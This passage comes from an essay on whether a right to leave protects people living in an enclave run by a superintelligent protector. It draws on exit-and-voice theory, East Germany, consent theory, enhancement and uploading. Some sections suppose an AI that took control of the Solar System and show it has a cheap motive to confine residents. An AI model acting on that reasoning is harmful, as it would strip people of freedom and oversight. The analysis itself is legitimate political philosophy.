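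In 2017, William Roberts Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder published a game that models citizens and the state, and it fits an enclave with little change. Suppose the protector has taken over a valley that a resident loves and filled it with machinery. Having the valley is worth 1 to each of them. The resident can put up with the loss, leave, or complain. If the resident complains, the protector can return the valley or ignore the complaint. If it ignores the complaint, the resident can still leave or stay. Let E be what leaving is worth to the resident compared with staying without the valley, c what the resident loses by complaining (more than zero), and L what the protector gains from having the resident there.

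| What happens | Resident's payoff | Protector's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resident says nothing and stays | 0 | 1 + L |
| Resident leaves at once | E | 1 |
| Resident complains, protector returns the valley | 1 − c | L |
| Resident complains in vain, then leaves | E − c | 1 |
| Resident complains in vain, then stays | −c | 1 + L |

If E is below zero, the resident will stay whatever happens, so the protector does better by ignoring the complaint and keeping both the valley and the resident (a payoff of 1 + L) than by returning the valley (a payoff of L). If E is above zero, a resident whose complaint fails will leave, so the protector must choose between returning the valley, for a payoff of L, and keeping it but losing the resident, for a payoff of 1. The protector therefore returns the valley only if E is above zero and L is above 1, meaning that the resident has somewhere better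 to go and the protector values the resident more than the valley.

L is zero for a protector that needs nobody. It keeps the valley however attractive the outside becomes, so improving the exit does nothing for the people who stay. The residents can foresee this, and since complaining would leave them worse off, nobody complains. Those with somewhere better to go leave, and the rest stay in silence, which an observer might easily mistake for contentment.

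In *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, Gehlbach reaches a related result by treating voice as participation in an organization's decisions. When a departure would hurt the leaders, they can prevent it by choosing a better policy, and members with a voice get a share of the resulting surplus. When a departure wouldn't hurt the leaders, the only surplus is the trouble members avoid by not leaving, and the leaders have no reason to change the policy to spare them that.

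All of this assumes that the protector is indifferent to the resident. A protector that cared about people would give the valley back on hearing how much the resident missed it, or would never have taken it. But the resident would then have the valley because of the protector's kindness, and would have it even if the gate were shut.

The protector might instead value the enclave itself, as people value a rare species or an old city. Departures would then be a loss to it, and L would rise above zero, probably by more when fewer people remain. A protector that wants a living human society loses almost nothing when one of a million residents leaves, but it may lose a great deal when one of the last five hundred does. The early leavers, who on Hirschman's account include the best critics, would have the least influence.

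A protector that values the enclave also has a motive to lock people in. Suppose shutting the gate reduces its payoff by w. It then keeps both the valley and the resident, for a payoff of 1 + L − w. This is better than returning the valley whenever w is less than 1, and better than letting the resident go whenever w is less than L. For a superintelligence, w would probably be very small. The more it wants people to stay, the more their threat to leave might influence it, but the stronger its motive to confine them. A protector has to win its residents over only if it wants them to stay and cannot easily confine them.

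Reputation looks more promising, because the protector could lose standing both when residents leave and when it locks them in. Other AI civilizations might watch how it treats weaker beings before deciding whether to trust it. If they took a stream of emigrants as a sign of bad treatment, L would rise, and if they took a closed gate as a worse sign, w would rise too. The watchers would have to matter to the protector, though, and be able to interpret what they saw. People also leave good homes out of curiosity or ambition, so a steady flow of emigrants would prove little by itself. The emigrants' reports would probably count for more than their numbers.

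Departures could also alert a well-meaning protector to a problem, as falling sales alert a conscientious manager. But a mind able to run an enclave could probably predict most discontent long before anyone left. It might learn more from open argument among the residents, which could reveal wants that neither they nor the protector had known about.

### East Germany before and after the Wall

The German Democratic Republic was founded in 1949 with roughly 18 million people. For its first twelve years, they could reach the West fairly easily through Berlin, where the border between the Soviet and western sectors was open. About 2.7 million left this way, including many doctors, engineers and skilled workers. A Hoover Institution essay describes this brain drain as a response to the Soviet economic model. In Hirschman's terms, losing people it badly needed should have given the state a strong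 reason to reform.

East Germany built a wall instead. About 30,000 people left in July 1961 alone, and on 13 August the government closed the border in Berlin. The game above fits this decision closely. The regime wanted to keep its workers, so L was high, and barbed wire and guards were easier for it than the reforms that might have persuaded people to stay.

For almost three decades after East Germany shut its border, very few frustrated emigrants turned to protest, as they should have if people simply choose between leaving and protesting. The state punished protest as well as flight, and it kept a narrow exit open for people it wanted to be rid of. West Germany paid for the release of more than 30,000 political prisoners, most of whom went west. The East German government also forced out some prominent critics, although ordinary workers could not leave. In 1976 it took away the dissident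 singer Wolf Biermann's citizenship while he was on a concert tour in Cologne.

In September 1989 Hungary let East Germans cross its border into Austria, and thousands of others took refuge in the West German embassy in Prague. About 344,000 people left East Germany that year, roughly 2 per cent of the population. The Monday demonstrations in Leipzig grew from about a thousand people in early September to around 70,000 on 9 October, when the security forces held back. The government opened the Wall a month later, and by October 1990 East Germany had become part of West Germany.

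Three years after unification, Hirschman (1993) argued in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* that mass flight and mass protest had brought the regime down together, although people had previously experienced them mainly as alternatives. He credited Detlef Pollack, a Leipzig sociologist who had watched the demonstrations closely, with pointing out that they contradicted Hirschman's original theory insofar as it treated exit and voice as rivals. His 1970 book had already allowed that the possibility of leaving can make complaints more effective, but in 1989 protest grew even as very large numbers of people actually left.

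A likely explanation is that the departures showed those who stayed how widespread discontent was, which can be hard to know under a regime that punishes open dissent. Once neighbours and colleagues started leaving for Hungary, everyone could also see that the state could no longer prevent people from acting on their discontent. Some who had kept quiet out of attachment to the country now had a reason to speak, because so many people were leaving it.

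Demonstrators in Leipzig voiced both responses, some chanting "We want out" and others "We're staying here". Activists who talked to Hirschman in 1992 remembered the second slogan as meaning that they would stay although they did not like it, or that the authorities would not get rid of them so easily. As evidence of strains in the alliance, Hirschman cites a Berlin newspaper report from September 1989 that would-be emigrants and reformers went separate ways during a Leipzig demonstration.

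The Albert Einstein Institution's *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* also singles out the two movements, from many causes, as the key factors in the regime's fall. Pfaff's *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (2006) builds a theory of how departures affect collective action. In an earlier article, Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim compared East German counties and found that protest increased with emigration up to a point and then declined. This suggests that some departures embolden those who stay, but too many take away the friends and colleagues they would have marched with.

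In 1953, about 331,000 people left East Germany, almost as many as in 1989, and Soviet tanks crushed a large uprising that June. In 1989 the Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. Leaving and protesting contributed a great deal to the revolution, but they succeeded only once the Soviet Union had declined to rescue the regime.

As in East Germany, residents of an enclave could learn from departures how their neighbours felt, and that might help them organize even if the protector cared nothing about losing people. But the protector would be harder to pressure than the East German leaders were. Those leaders had to rely on police and soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd of 70,000, whereas a protector would depend on no human guards. Free emigration also threatened the existence of the East German state, because anyone who left could become a citizen of the larger and richer half of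 the divided nation. A protector would still exist after every resident had left.

The notes to the 1993 article mention a different combination of voice and exit, from Cuba. An 1880 statute there set rules for how slave owners had to treat and pay the people they held. The historian Rebecca Scott found that many slaves, helped by abolitionists, won their freedom by bringing charges against owners who broke those rules. She called this "voice in pursuit of exit". A court could act on their complaints, so the complaints did not need to frighten the owners. An enclave could adopt a similar rule, under which a breach by the protector entitled residents to passage out and a settlement. The rule would need a court that the protector obeyed, but such a court could also order the protector to stop the breach, which would help the people who wanted to stay.

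### Staying as consent

Even if an open exit gives residents no leverage, it might affect the legitimacy of the protector's rule. This idea goes back at least to Plato's *Crito*, in which Socrates, awaiting execution, refuses to escape from prison. He imagines the laws of Athens telling him that any citizen who disliked them could have taken his property and left, and that by staying for seventy years Socrates had agreed to obey.

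In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick bases a model of a good society on the freedom to leave. He asks the reader to imagine creating a world and filling it with people, each of whom can also imagine another world and move there. A world is stable if nobody in it would rather live in one of the alternatives. The members of a stable world cannot exploit any one of them, because that person would leave for a world with better terms. Nor will they keep anyone who takes more from them than that person's presence is worth to them. Each member therefore receives roughly what their presence is worth to the others.

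Real people cannot create worlds, so Nozick proposed the nearest thing, a framework in which they may found and join communities of any kind. A community can have strict rules that a state would be wrong to impose on everyone, but it may not force outsiders to join or stop members from leaving. Some central authority has to settle disputes between communities and protect the right to leave. Nozick identified it with the minimal state he had defended earlier in the book, which does little more than protect people against force, theft and fraud.

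A human enclave could be one community in such a framework, but the thought experiment assumes that other communities want the person thinking of leaving. Human labour would be worth little or nothing to a civilization of much faster minds, so its communities might offer a human very little. Nozick also counted being good company or interesting to know as contributions, which improves humans' chances, though they couldn't rely on it. The protector would almost certainly also be the central authority, so residents could choose among local rules but not who enforced the framework.

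Chandran Kukathas relies on exit even more heavily. *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) describes society as a sea of islands, each an association with its own authority and no right to rule the others. A group may govern its members by customs that outsiders find oppressive, provided that the members go along with them and are free to leave. Kukathas speaks of acquiescence more than consent, because most people never choose the group they belong to and simply live with its authority. Freedom to leave makes that authority acceptable. A protector could cite this in its own defence, since it would need no vote or contract, only residents who were free to leave and stayed.

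But Kukathas had groups within a larger society in mind. In *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992), he wrote that the freedom to leave a community has substance only if a wider society is open to those who leave. A woman who breaks with a strict religious sect can find work, a flat and new friends in a city that the sect does not run. A human who leaves the enclave may find only the protector's civilization outside. Kukathas's argument would apply better to a village inside the enclave than to the enclave as a whole, because villagers could leave without leaving human society.

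David Hume attacked the idea that staying implies consent long before either of them wrote. *Of the Original Contract* (1748) asks whether a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages is really free to leave his country. Hume wrote that we might as well say a man consents to a captain's authority by remaining on a ship, even if he was carried aboard asleep and "must leap into the ocean and perish" if he leaves. Locke's man in the locked room also woke somewhere he had not chosen to be.

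Hume's point is partly that leaving can be too difficult, which a protector could remedy by providing safe transport and a safe place to go. But he also argued that staying can imply consent only where people believe the matter depends on their choice. People born under a government usually believe they already owe it obedience, so staying doesn't express a decision. The same would be true of children born in an enclave, and of adults who had never thought of leaving as a way to refuse consent.

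A. John Simmons tried to specify when silence counts as consent. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), he describes a company chairman who announces a new time for a meeting and asks for objections. The silence that follows counts as consent because everyone knows what it will mean, has a clear period in which to object, can object easily, and will not suffer badly for doing so. A protector could imitate this by asking each adult every ten years to accept its rule or leave, explaining the question in plain language, and paying for the journey. Residents who then chose to stay would come much closer to consenting than Hume's sleeper did.

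An offer to leave or obey can create an obligation only if the person making it already has authority over the place, as a chairman has over a meeting or a landlord over a building. Suppose the passenger in the ship story wakes instead on his own boat, which strangers seized during the night. They tell him that he may take a comfortable dinghy to a pleasant island or stay aboard under their orders. He loves the boat, so he stays. He had a fair idea of the alternatives and could have left safely, but he has not given the strangers a right to command him, because they had no right to make him choose.

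Whether the protector has that authority depends on how the enclave came about. If the protector built a habitat in empty space and invited people to move in on known terms, it has a fair claim to set those terms. If it took control of the Solar System and then reserved Earth for the humans already living there, letting them leave does not settle whether it had the right to take control. The pedestrians who stay on Yudkowsky's Old Earth show that they prefer Earth to uploading, but they may still not accept the Sysop.

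### Free to leave, but without a say

Taylor, a republican in Pettit's sense, values exit because it can limit domination, not because he treats it as a form of consent. Republicans have usually relied on voice to limit domination, through elections, courts, protest and a free press, and Taylor thinks they have neglected markets. He cites Adam Smith's remark that a tradesman with a hundred or a thousand customers is obliged to all of them but does not depend absolutely on any one. Taylor likewise wants wives, workers and citizens to have many possible partners, employers and towns, with enough public help to move between them.

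Under his proposal, exit is fully effective only if it is "legally enabled, economically feasible, and costly to potential abusers". The protector can meet the first two conditions by issuing permits and paying for journeys. Generosity alone cannot meet the third, because departing residents take away nothing that the protector wants.

Taylor's discussion of schools suggests one way to make a protector lose something when residents leave. He favours letting parents who leave a bad school take their child's share of public spending with them, so that the school loses money. Similarly, each resident of an enclave could own a share of the outside world's matter or energy, lend it to a protector of their choice, and take it back on leaving. A protector that treated people badly would then grow poorer as they left. But this would require several protectors competing for residents, and each would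 have to respect ownership claims that it was strong enough to ignore. Each would also gain the same reason East Germany had to stop people from leaving.

Other political theorists doubt that even a well-funded exit can replace voice. Nien-hê Hsieh argues that workers need a way to contest decisions without quitting, because many of them are in bad jobs that are hard to leave. Richard Dagger fears that people who move easily between cities start to shop for services as customers and stop governing themselves as citizens. Pettit himself rejects the idea that moving away can restrain a state. Taylor replies that public policy can make leaving easier, and that strengthening voice directly gives officials discretion they may abuse. But he accepts that voice matters more with national governments, which most people cannot easily escape.

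His warning about officials has some force in an enclave, because a protector that set up and supervised the residents' parliament could decide which complaints reached the agenda. But the alternative he recommends works through the damage that departures do. If departures don't harm the protector, residents who followed his advice would give up a weak form of influence for one that might not exist.

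The deeper objection is that exit and self-government are different goods, and people can have one without the other. Hotel guests can check out at any time, but they do not vote on the rules. They don't mind, because they have homes elsewhere and will soon leave. Someone who lives in the hotel for life and raises children there has a much stronger claim to a say in how it operates, and the freedom to leave does not answer that claim.

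Puerto Ricans, for example, are United States citizens and may move to any of the fifty states. While they live on the island, they cannot vote for president in the general election, and their one representative in the House cannot vote on the final passage of laws. In 2016 Congress created a financial oversight board that can overrule the island's elected government on its budget. The freedom to move has not ended the complaint that people on the island live under laws made by a legislature in which they have no vote. But those who move to a state can vote for members of Congress, and they can use that vote on behalf of the people they left behind.

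Joining the civilization outside might work in the same way if former residents could take part in its decisions. They could then speak for the enclave from a position that nobody inside it could reach. Their usefulness would depend on whether they still cared about the enclave after enhancement or uploading had changed them, and the remaining residents would be relying on representatives they had not chosen and could not dismiss.

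Self-government inside the enclave would serve the residents more directly. The protector could leave schools, land, policing and marriage to human institutions and keep only defence for itself. It might still be able to overrule those institutions, as Congress can overrule Puerto Rico's government, but residents who disliked a school or a land law could change it without leaving home. They would also have human officials who needed their votes and so had reason to worry if residents began to leave.

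## Enhancement and uploading as ways out

An enclave passes the exit test if its residents may leave or transform themselves, but a right to leave a place does not obviously include a right to change oneself. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right to leave any country, but that right does not entitle a resident to enhancement if they want to stay in the enclave.

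One practical reason to join the right to leave with the right to transform oneself is that an ordinary human would have little to do among much faster minds. A protector that let people leave but forbade enhancement both before and after departure would therefore be offering them very little. Enhancement would be part of emigrating, much as learning the language is now. But this argument supports only as much change as life outside requires, and only for people who intend to leave.

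A deeper reason for the right to transform oneself applies even to people who want to stay. Crossing a border does not extend a ninety-year lifespan. A protector that forbids people to lengthen their lives or enlarge their understanding controls how long they live and what they can think about, and many people would find that more confining than limits on where they can go.

### Morphological freedom

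Transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond human biological limits, call the right to change oneself morphological freedom. The philosopher Max More linked it to self-ownership and self-direction in the 1990s. Anders Sandberg (2013), in *Morphological Freedom*, an essay based on a talk he gave in Berlin in 2001, derives it from more familiar rights:

1. People have a right to life, without which no other right means anything.
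2. They have a right to seek happiness, because a life with no chance of it is hardly worth protecting.
3. People differ in what makes them happy and disagree about how to get it, so they need freedom to act on their own judgement.
4. Anyone who can threaten a person's body can make that person obey, so life and freedom require a right to one's own body.
5. Some people's happiness depends on changing their bodies, so these rights include a right to modify the body.
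6. Thinking is not separate from the body, so freedom of thought includes freedom to change the brain.

The fourth step is hard to deny, but it concerns interference by others and isn't enough to support the fifth. A person's happiness might depend on having their neighbour's garden, but that would give them no right to it. The fifth step is more plausible only because a person's body already belongs to them, so the argument depends mainly on self-ownership. But ownership normally has limits. People may repaint their houses, for example, but may not fill them with explosives. Self-ownership therefore strongly supports changes that mainly affect the person who makes them, and gives much weaker support to changes that make that person dangerous.

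Sandberg allows no such exception. He holds that no social circumstances make it acceptable to overrule someone's morphological freedom. A critic in The New Atlantis described the idea as an attempt to push modern liberalism to its "furthest logical extreme". But Sandberg's own derivation suggests a limit. If every other right depends on the right to life, a change that threatens other people's lives should give way to that right. His later chapter, *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, has a section on limits.

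The argument he finds most compelling concerns coerced change. He thinks governments and large organisations have always committed the worst abuses of biomedicine, because their mistakes reach everyone, while an individual's mistakes mostly affect only that individual. He imagines a health official who wants to cure disabled people because their care is expensive. Many of them see their disability as part of who they are, and would experience a compulsory cure as an attack on their dignity.

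Sandberg argues that a ban on forced treatment would not be enough, because the official could still put pressure on people who refused, for example by denouncing them as a waste of public money. He also expects support for a ban to fade as the technology becomes familiar, whereas people will keep defending a right they use for their own purposes.

Residents of an enclave would have good reason to want protection from coerced change, since a superintelligent protector could alter them far more thoroughly than any health service could. But the protector could rule out coerced change without permitting voluntary change, by promising never to alter anyone, willing or unwilling. Sandberg thinks that protection from coerced change and the freedom to change voluntarily belong together, but his reason is a prediction about public support, and a protector's rules might not depend on public support.

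Morphological freedom is also a negative right. If Sandberg wants green skin, others may not stop him, but they do not have to help him get it. If the residents of an enclave could never invent radical enhancement themselves, a protector that knew how to do it could withhold that knowledge without violating their morphological freedom, even though none of them would ever change as a result.

### What radical enhancement might cost

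Nicholas Agar is the best-known philosophical critic of going far beyond human limits, though he does not object to enhancement itself. *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), a blog post about his work, notes that he had earlier defended a liberal position on positive eugenics. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues against four advocates of radical enhancement, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for anti-ageing therapies.

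*Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021), a sympathetic but critical study, reports that Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which improves abilities to levels within or close to what is now possible for humans, but rejects radical enhancement, which greatly exceeds those levels. His examples of the human range include Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed and the longevity of Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997.

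Agar's argument rests on what he calls species relativism, the claim that members of one species may properly value experiences and ways of life that have no value for members of another. Humans value friendship, sport, music and family life in forms that suit human abilities, and someone who changes those abilities enough may stop valuing these things. The new life may be excellent by the enhanced being's standards, but the person deciding whether to enhance is still human and has reason to judge by human standards. Agar thinks radical enhancement is often a net loss by those standards.

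If a mother sped up her thinking a thousandfold, the six seconds her son takes to say something at breakfast would feel to her like an hour and forty minutes. She could slow down for him, but she would be giving up her new ability in order to keep what she had before. She might also stop wanting to have breakfast with him, and feel no loss.

She might be glad that she enhanced herself, but that would not refute Agar. Someone who took a drug that made them love counting blades of grass would also be grateful for it. If a change alters the standards a person uses to judge it, their later approval is poor evidence that they chose well.

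Enhancement could also harm people who never enhanced themselves. A chess club can survive one genius, but if half its members become unbeatable, the others no longer get the close games they joined for. Similar problems could arise in a school, an orchestra or a parliament. Some residents would then enhance themselves only to keep up, and even without coercion, the enclave could end up with a way of life that hardly anyone wanted.

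Blackford doubts that humans share a rich enough set of values for Agar to appeal to. People disagree about what matters, and many resent the limits of their bodies, so human values may favour going beyond those limits. He also rejects Agar's suggestion that radical enhancement would probably create reproductive barriers and so produce beings who are not human. Ageless people might well go on marrying ordinary ones. Ordinary ageing already takes away much of what people value, so it is odd to regard only the cure for ageing as a loss.

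These replies work against the claim that every human has reason to refuse radical enhancement. They are less convincing for a person whose deepest attachments it really would dissolve. But even if Agar is right about everyone, he has shown only that radical enhancement is a bad choice, and free adults may make bad choices about their own lives. A case for forbidding it has to rest on harm to others. Blackford himself fears one such harm, that enhanced and unenhanced people might lose their spontaneous empathy for each other and become hostile.

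### A choice that nobody can preview

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul asks how anyone can rationally choose a change of this kind. She calls an experience transformative if people learn something from it that they could learn only by having it, and if it also changes the preferences by which they judge it. Her opening example is an offer to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted and say they love it, but they are judging it by the preferences they have as vampires.

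People usually make a big decision by imagining how each option would turn out and picking the one that seems best. Paul argues that this method fails for a choice like becoming a vampire. You cannot tell what being one would be worth to you, and it is unclear whether to judge by your current preferences or the ones you would acquire. She proposes asking instead whether you want to find out what the new life and its preferences would be like. Either answer is reasonable, and you can give one without knowing how the new life would feel.

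A protector that used Paul's argument to refuse everyone radical enhancement would also have to forbid people to have a first child, which is one of Paul's own examples of a transformative experience. In both cases people would be agreeing to become something they cannot imagine, so by this argument their consent would not be informed and would not count. People who turn enhancement down are no better informed about what they are missing.

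Blackford points out that people already manage transformative choices, such as becoming parents, doctors or soldiers. They have watched others do it, and their present values include some willingness to change. He borrows a distinction between aspiration and adventure from the philosopher Agnes Callard. A medical student aspires to something she has seen, while a young traveller on an adventure does not know what she will find. Radical enhancement would begin as an adventure, because no one has tried it. Blackford therefore recommends reaching it through moderate enhancement, with pauses to look at the results. In an enclave, that advice would be much easier to follow if the people who went first still lived nearby.

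### Changing inside the enclave or outside it

In 1929 the scientist J. D. Bernal predicted that humanity might split over this question. As Blackford recounts, Bernal expected one part to develop "a fully balanced humanity" and the other to grope unsteadily beyond it. An enclave looks like a natural home for the first group, but that makes it hard to decide where the second should live.

If the protector allows radical enhancement inside the enclave, the enclave may no longer preserve the ordinary human life it was meant to protect. Within a generation, most residents could be people who were ordinary humans only as children. If the protector allows enhancement only outside, anyone who wants to change has to give up their home, and that loss can be large enough to deter people as effectively as a ban. A man who wants to live for 400 years, for example, would have to leave his children, even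 though nothing about living longer requires him to be apart from them.

The seriousness of the first problem depends on the enclave's purpose. Enhancement can defeat the purpose of preserving a human way of life, but not that of keeping particular people safe, because the enhanced are still the people the protector promised to keep safe. *Sanctuary for Humans* includes both purposes. It reserves its territory "for humans and humans only", but it also promises safety to everyone now alive. A resident who could be expelled for changing too much does not have that assurance, and would have to keep wondering how much they could change before they no longer counted as human.

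Exile is easier to defend when people accepted it as a condition of joining. A monk who decides to marry has to leave the monastery, and few would call this a punishment, because he joined knowing the rule and has a wider society to return to. Most residents of an enclave would have been born there rather than choosing to join. Exile would also remove the enhanced neighbours who could tell others what enhancement is like, so each new candidate would have to decide without that knowledge.

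The enclave could reduce the conflict by dividing itself into districts. One valley could keep to ordinary human limits while the next let people exceed them, and a resident who outgrew the first could move a few miles and still see their family. This would address Agar's worry fairly well, since people who wanted human-scale schools and chess clubs could keep them, but it would do little about dangers that spread between districts.

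Readers who commented on *Sanctuary for Humans* argued about a different danger, that people might ruin their own minds. One imagined three brilliant neurologists who spend years planning an improvement and succeed, while a million careless people "give themselves new mental illnesses". Devout people might ask for perfect certainty in God and receive it. Another thought people should not lose the option merely because they were incompetent at first, and suggested they begin by becoming smarter. An enclave could follow that advice by allowing small changes early and larger ones to people who had shown they understood them. The rule would be paternalistic, but it would leave the option open.

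### Which limits safety can justify

Moravec would send transformed people away for safety, because humans lack the built-in laws that bind his robot companies. He thought the lack of such laws mattered little while people kept ordinary bodies, since robots could guard them and even rebuild the injured from fragments, but that a transformed human could do far more harm. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a forum post, raises a similar worry about uploads, which could think very fast, modify themselves and lose their connection with humanity.

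The argument depends on three premises: some transformed people could kill a great many others, nothing would reliably restrain them, and those who stayed behind could not be defended. The third is doubtful in an enclave whose protector is, by definition, far more capable than humans. If it can keep rival superintelligences out, it can presumably defend residents against someone with ten times the usual human memory. The danger becomes serious only when a resident is almost too powerful for the protector to contain, or to contain in time.

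Safety therefore justifies limits on particular powers, such as unlimited self-copying, control of weapons or repeated self-redesign with nobody checking the results, but not a general requirement to remain human. Moravec's bounds apply to longevity as well as intelligence, yet a woman of 400 is not obviously more dangerous than a woman of 40. Danger also does not explain why people who leave should lose their income and legal protection as well as their right to live on Earth.

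Exile may not remove the danger. Moravec expected superintelligence to grow without restriction in space, and suggested that the companies might have to extend their policing into a planetary defence. Someone who left as a moderately enhanced human could come back much more powerful. Distance would give Earth some warning, but the people there would still depend on the defence. A defence strong enough to protect them from returning exiles could probably also handle people who stayed on Earth and changed themselves much less.

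As an alternative to exile, the protector could let people transform themselves on Earth if they accepted built-in laws like those of the companies. Some would prefer this to losing their families. But the laws would alter their motives. Sandberg's argument covers only informed, consenting adults, and he sets aside deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems as a hard case. Anyone who agreed only to avoid exile would have some reason to call the change coerced. Offering this choice is still better than offering exile alone, as long as those who refuse it may stay as they are.

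### Whether an upload is the same person

An upload might be a new person who remembers the life of someone now dead, whereas someone who walks out through a gate is certainly the same person on the other side. Whether an upload is the same person as the original depends on what makes someone the same person over time and on how the upload is made.

On psychological views, a person survives if their memories, intentions and character continue in the right way. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagines a machine that scans and destroys his body on Earth and builds an exact replica on Mars. He argues that this would be about as good as ordinary survival, because psychological continuity matters and strict identity does not. On the biological view, which Eric Olson defended in *The Human Animal* (1997), each of us is a living organism. An organism cannot be transferred as data,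 so on this view a computer running a person's memories is not that person, however accurate the memories are.

David Chalmers compared several methods of uploading in a 2010 paper on the singularity. In the gradual version, engineers replace one per cent of a man's brain each month with circuits that work the same way. So little changes each month that it seems absurd to say he dies in any particular one. If he survives every month, he is still alive after a hundred, when his brain is wholly artificial. Chalmers set this against a pessimistic argument about copying. If a scan leaves the original man unharmed, the upload seems to be someone else. Destroying the original during the scan does not seem to give the upload a better claim to be him, so destructive uploading seems to kill him. Chalmers considered gradual replacement the safest method.

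| Method | Psychological view | Biological view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradual replacement | The person survives if memory and character carry over | The organism ends at some stage, though perhaps at no clear moment |
| Destructive scanning | Survival, or something about as good, unless the break in continuity matters | Death, followed by a new being |
| Copying that spares the original | Two successors with the same past, who cannot both be the original | The original survives and the copy is someone else |

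Susan Schneider is more doubtful than Chalmers. In *Artificial You* (2019), she rejects the idea that a mind is a program that can move between machines, and notes that ordinary objects follow a continuous path through space while an upload's data jumps from one place to another. She is also wary of gradual replacement and very extensive enhancement, because on some theories the person would cease to exist partway through. If she is right, enhancement could also kill someone without anyone noticing.

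All this assumes that the upload is conscious. If it is not, nobody has survived, whatever the upload reports. A protector might know the answers to these questions, but residents could not check them independently. An enclave should not rely on uploading as its only exit, because even people who expected to survive it might be wrong. The protector could still permit uploading, as some countries permit assisted dying, if it told people about the dispute.

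### One copy leaves and the original stays

Suppose that Ruth wants to join the civilization outside, while her husband wants her at home. The protector scans her brain without harming her. A copy of Ruth wakes up outside and starts to explore, while Ruth wakes up in the clinic and goes home. A week later she still longs to see the outside, so she goes to the gate and asks to leave. The protector replies that she has already left, because it counts the copy's departure as hers.

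On the biological view, nobody has left the enclave, because Ruth has remained inside and her copy was created outside. Ruth has exercised a right to create someone, which is closer to having a child than to emigrating. The copy needs freedoms of its own, including the freedom to leave wherever it now runs, and Ruth cannot waive them by signing a consent form.

Psychological views of identity give a more complicated answer. Before the scan, Ruth could expect two people to remember her life and share her plans afterward. They lead different lives, so they cannot both be her, and one might say that the woman with the original body has the better claim to be Ruth. Parfit would care less about who counts as Ruth. In his view, the copy gives her nearly everything she could want from leaving, so the day before the scan she could reasonably have thought her plan to leave was about to succeed.

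But Ruth, still at the gate, has gained nothing from that success. She and the copy have had separate experiences since they woke up, and she has seen only the clinic and her own kitchen. A right to leave protects people who are inside and want to go out. Ruth is one of them, so she keeps that right however many copies of her leave. If the protector keeps the gate shut, it is holding her captive.

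A destructive scan would leave no original behind to complain. The copy outside would probably say it was satisfied, and the original would be dead or, on a psychological view of personal identity, would have become the copy. A protector that disliked complaints would therefore have a motive to offer only destructive scans.

Moravec's plan would remove the complaint in another way, by altering the copy that stays so that it prefers staying. The person may have agreed to this before the copying. But once there are two people, the one about to lose her wish to travel can object on her own behalf, even if the other is enthusiastic. The clinic would at least have to wake her and ask for her consent again.

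### How near brain emulation is

No one can upload a human today, and research reports from 2025 and 2026 indicate that it is far off. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviews progress on five species, from a tiny worm to humans, and distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation reproduces what a brain does, while an emulation also reproduces, at some chosen level of detail, the processes inside the brain that cause it. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate their style, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

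An emulation requires a map of the brain's connections, recordings of its activity and a computer model that fits both. Scientists have complete maps for the worm and for the adult fruit fly, whose brain has about 140,000 neurons. No one has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once with single-neuron precision.

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The largest piece mapped in enough detail to show individual connections between them is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole. Software identified some 16,000 neurons in it, but experts had fully checked only 104 of those in the original release, spending more than three and a half hours on each. At that speed, checking a whole brain would take one person about 150 million years of full-time work, though AI tools are quickly reducing the time needed.

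Imaging is a bottleneck too. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that scanning one human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes running in parallel. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) sets a budget of $100 billion for a complete human map and forecasts that the cost per neuron will fall towards one dollar by 2030. At the roughly $100 per neuron of recent zebrafish projects, a human map would cost about $8.6 trillion. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that just proofreading the map of a mouse brain, with its 70 million neurons, would cost $7 billion to $21 billion.

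Computing power is less of an obstacle. One team has simulated 86 billion neurons on a cluster of 14,012 graphics processors, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. But the team inferred the wiring from coarse brain scans, so the simulation is not an upload of anyone. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that researchers will probably never be able to record activity in detail across a whole human brain, and that they will have to learn to infer a brain's activity from its structure.

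The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists now think human emulation will happen, probably in a few decades. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* is more guarded, describing a 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang that found a complete map of human brain connections to be far beyond what is now technically or economically feasible. The review also stresses that a living brain keeps changing, so a copy starts to go out of date immediately. This matters most for Ruth's kind of copying, where the original goes on living.

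These estimates don't apply to a civilization much more capable than ours, which might solve in a month problems that human laboratories could not solve in a century. With current methods, uploading would involve fixing a dead brain with chemicals, cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick and imaging each one to map the connections. This destructive scanning is the method of uploading that looks most like death. The gradual replacement that Chalmers preferred would require a different technology, artificial neurons that could take over from living ones inside a working brain.

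A dispute in March 2026 showed how hard it is to tell whether an upload has worked, even for an insect. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Michael Andregg (2026) announced that his company, Eon Systems, had combined the fly's wiring map with a simple model of neurons to control a virtual body. He claimed 91 per cent accuracy in behaviour. Two weeks later, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, another group released a preprint in which a network based on a worm's wiring also controlled a virtual fly body. This suggests that lifelike movement is weak evidence that a fly's brain has been copied. Carboncopies, a foundation devoted to brain emulation, called for agreed criteria of success before anyone made such claims.

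Residents of an enclave would face the same difficulty with more at stake. They could ask a neighbour who had uploaded whether he was still himself, but the answer would be yes whether he had survived or a good enough imitation had replaced him.

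## When a permitted exit is a real option

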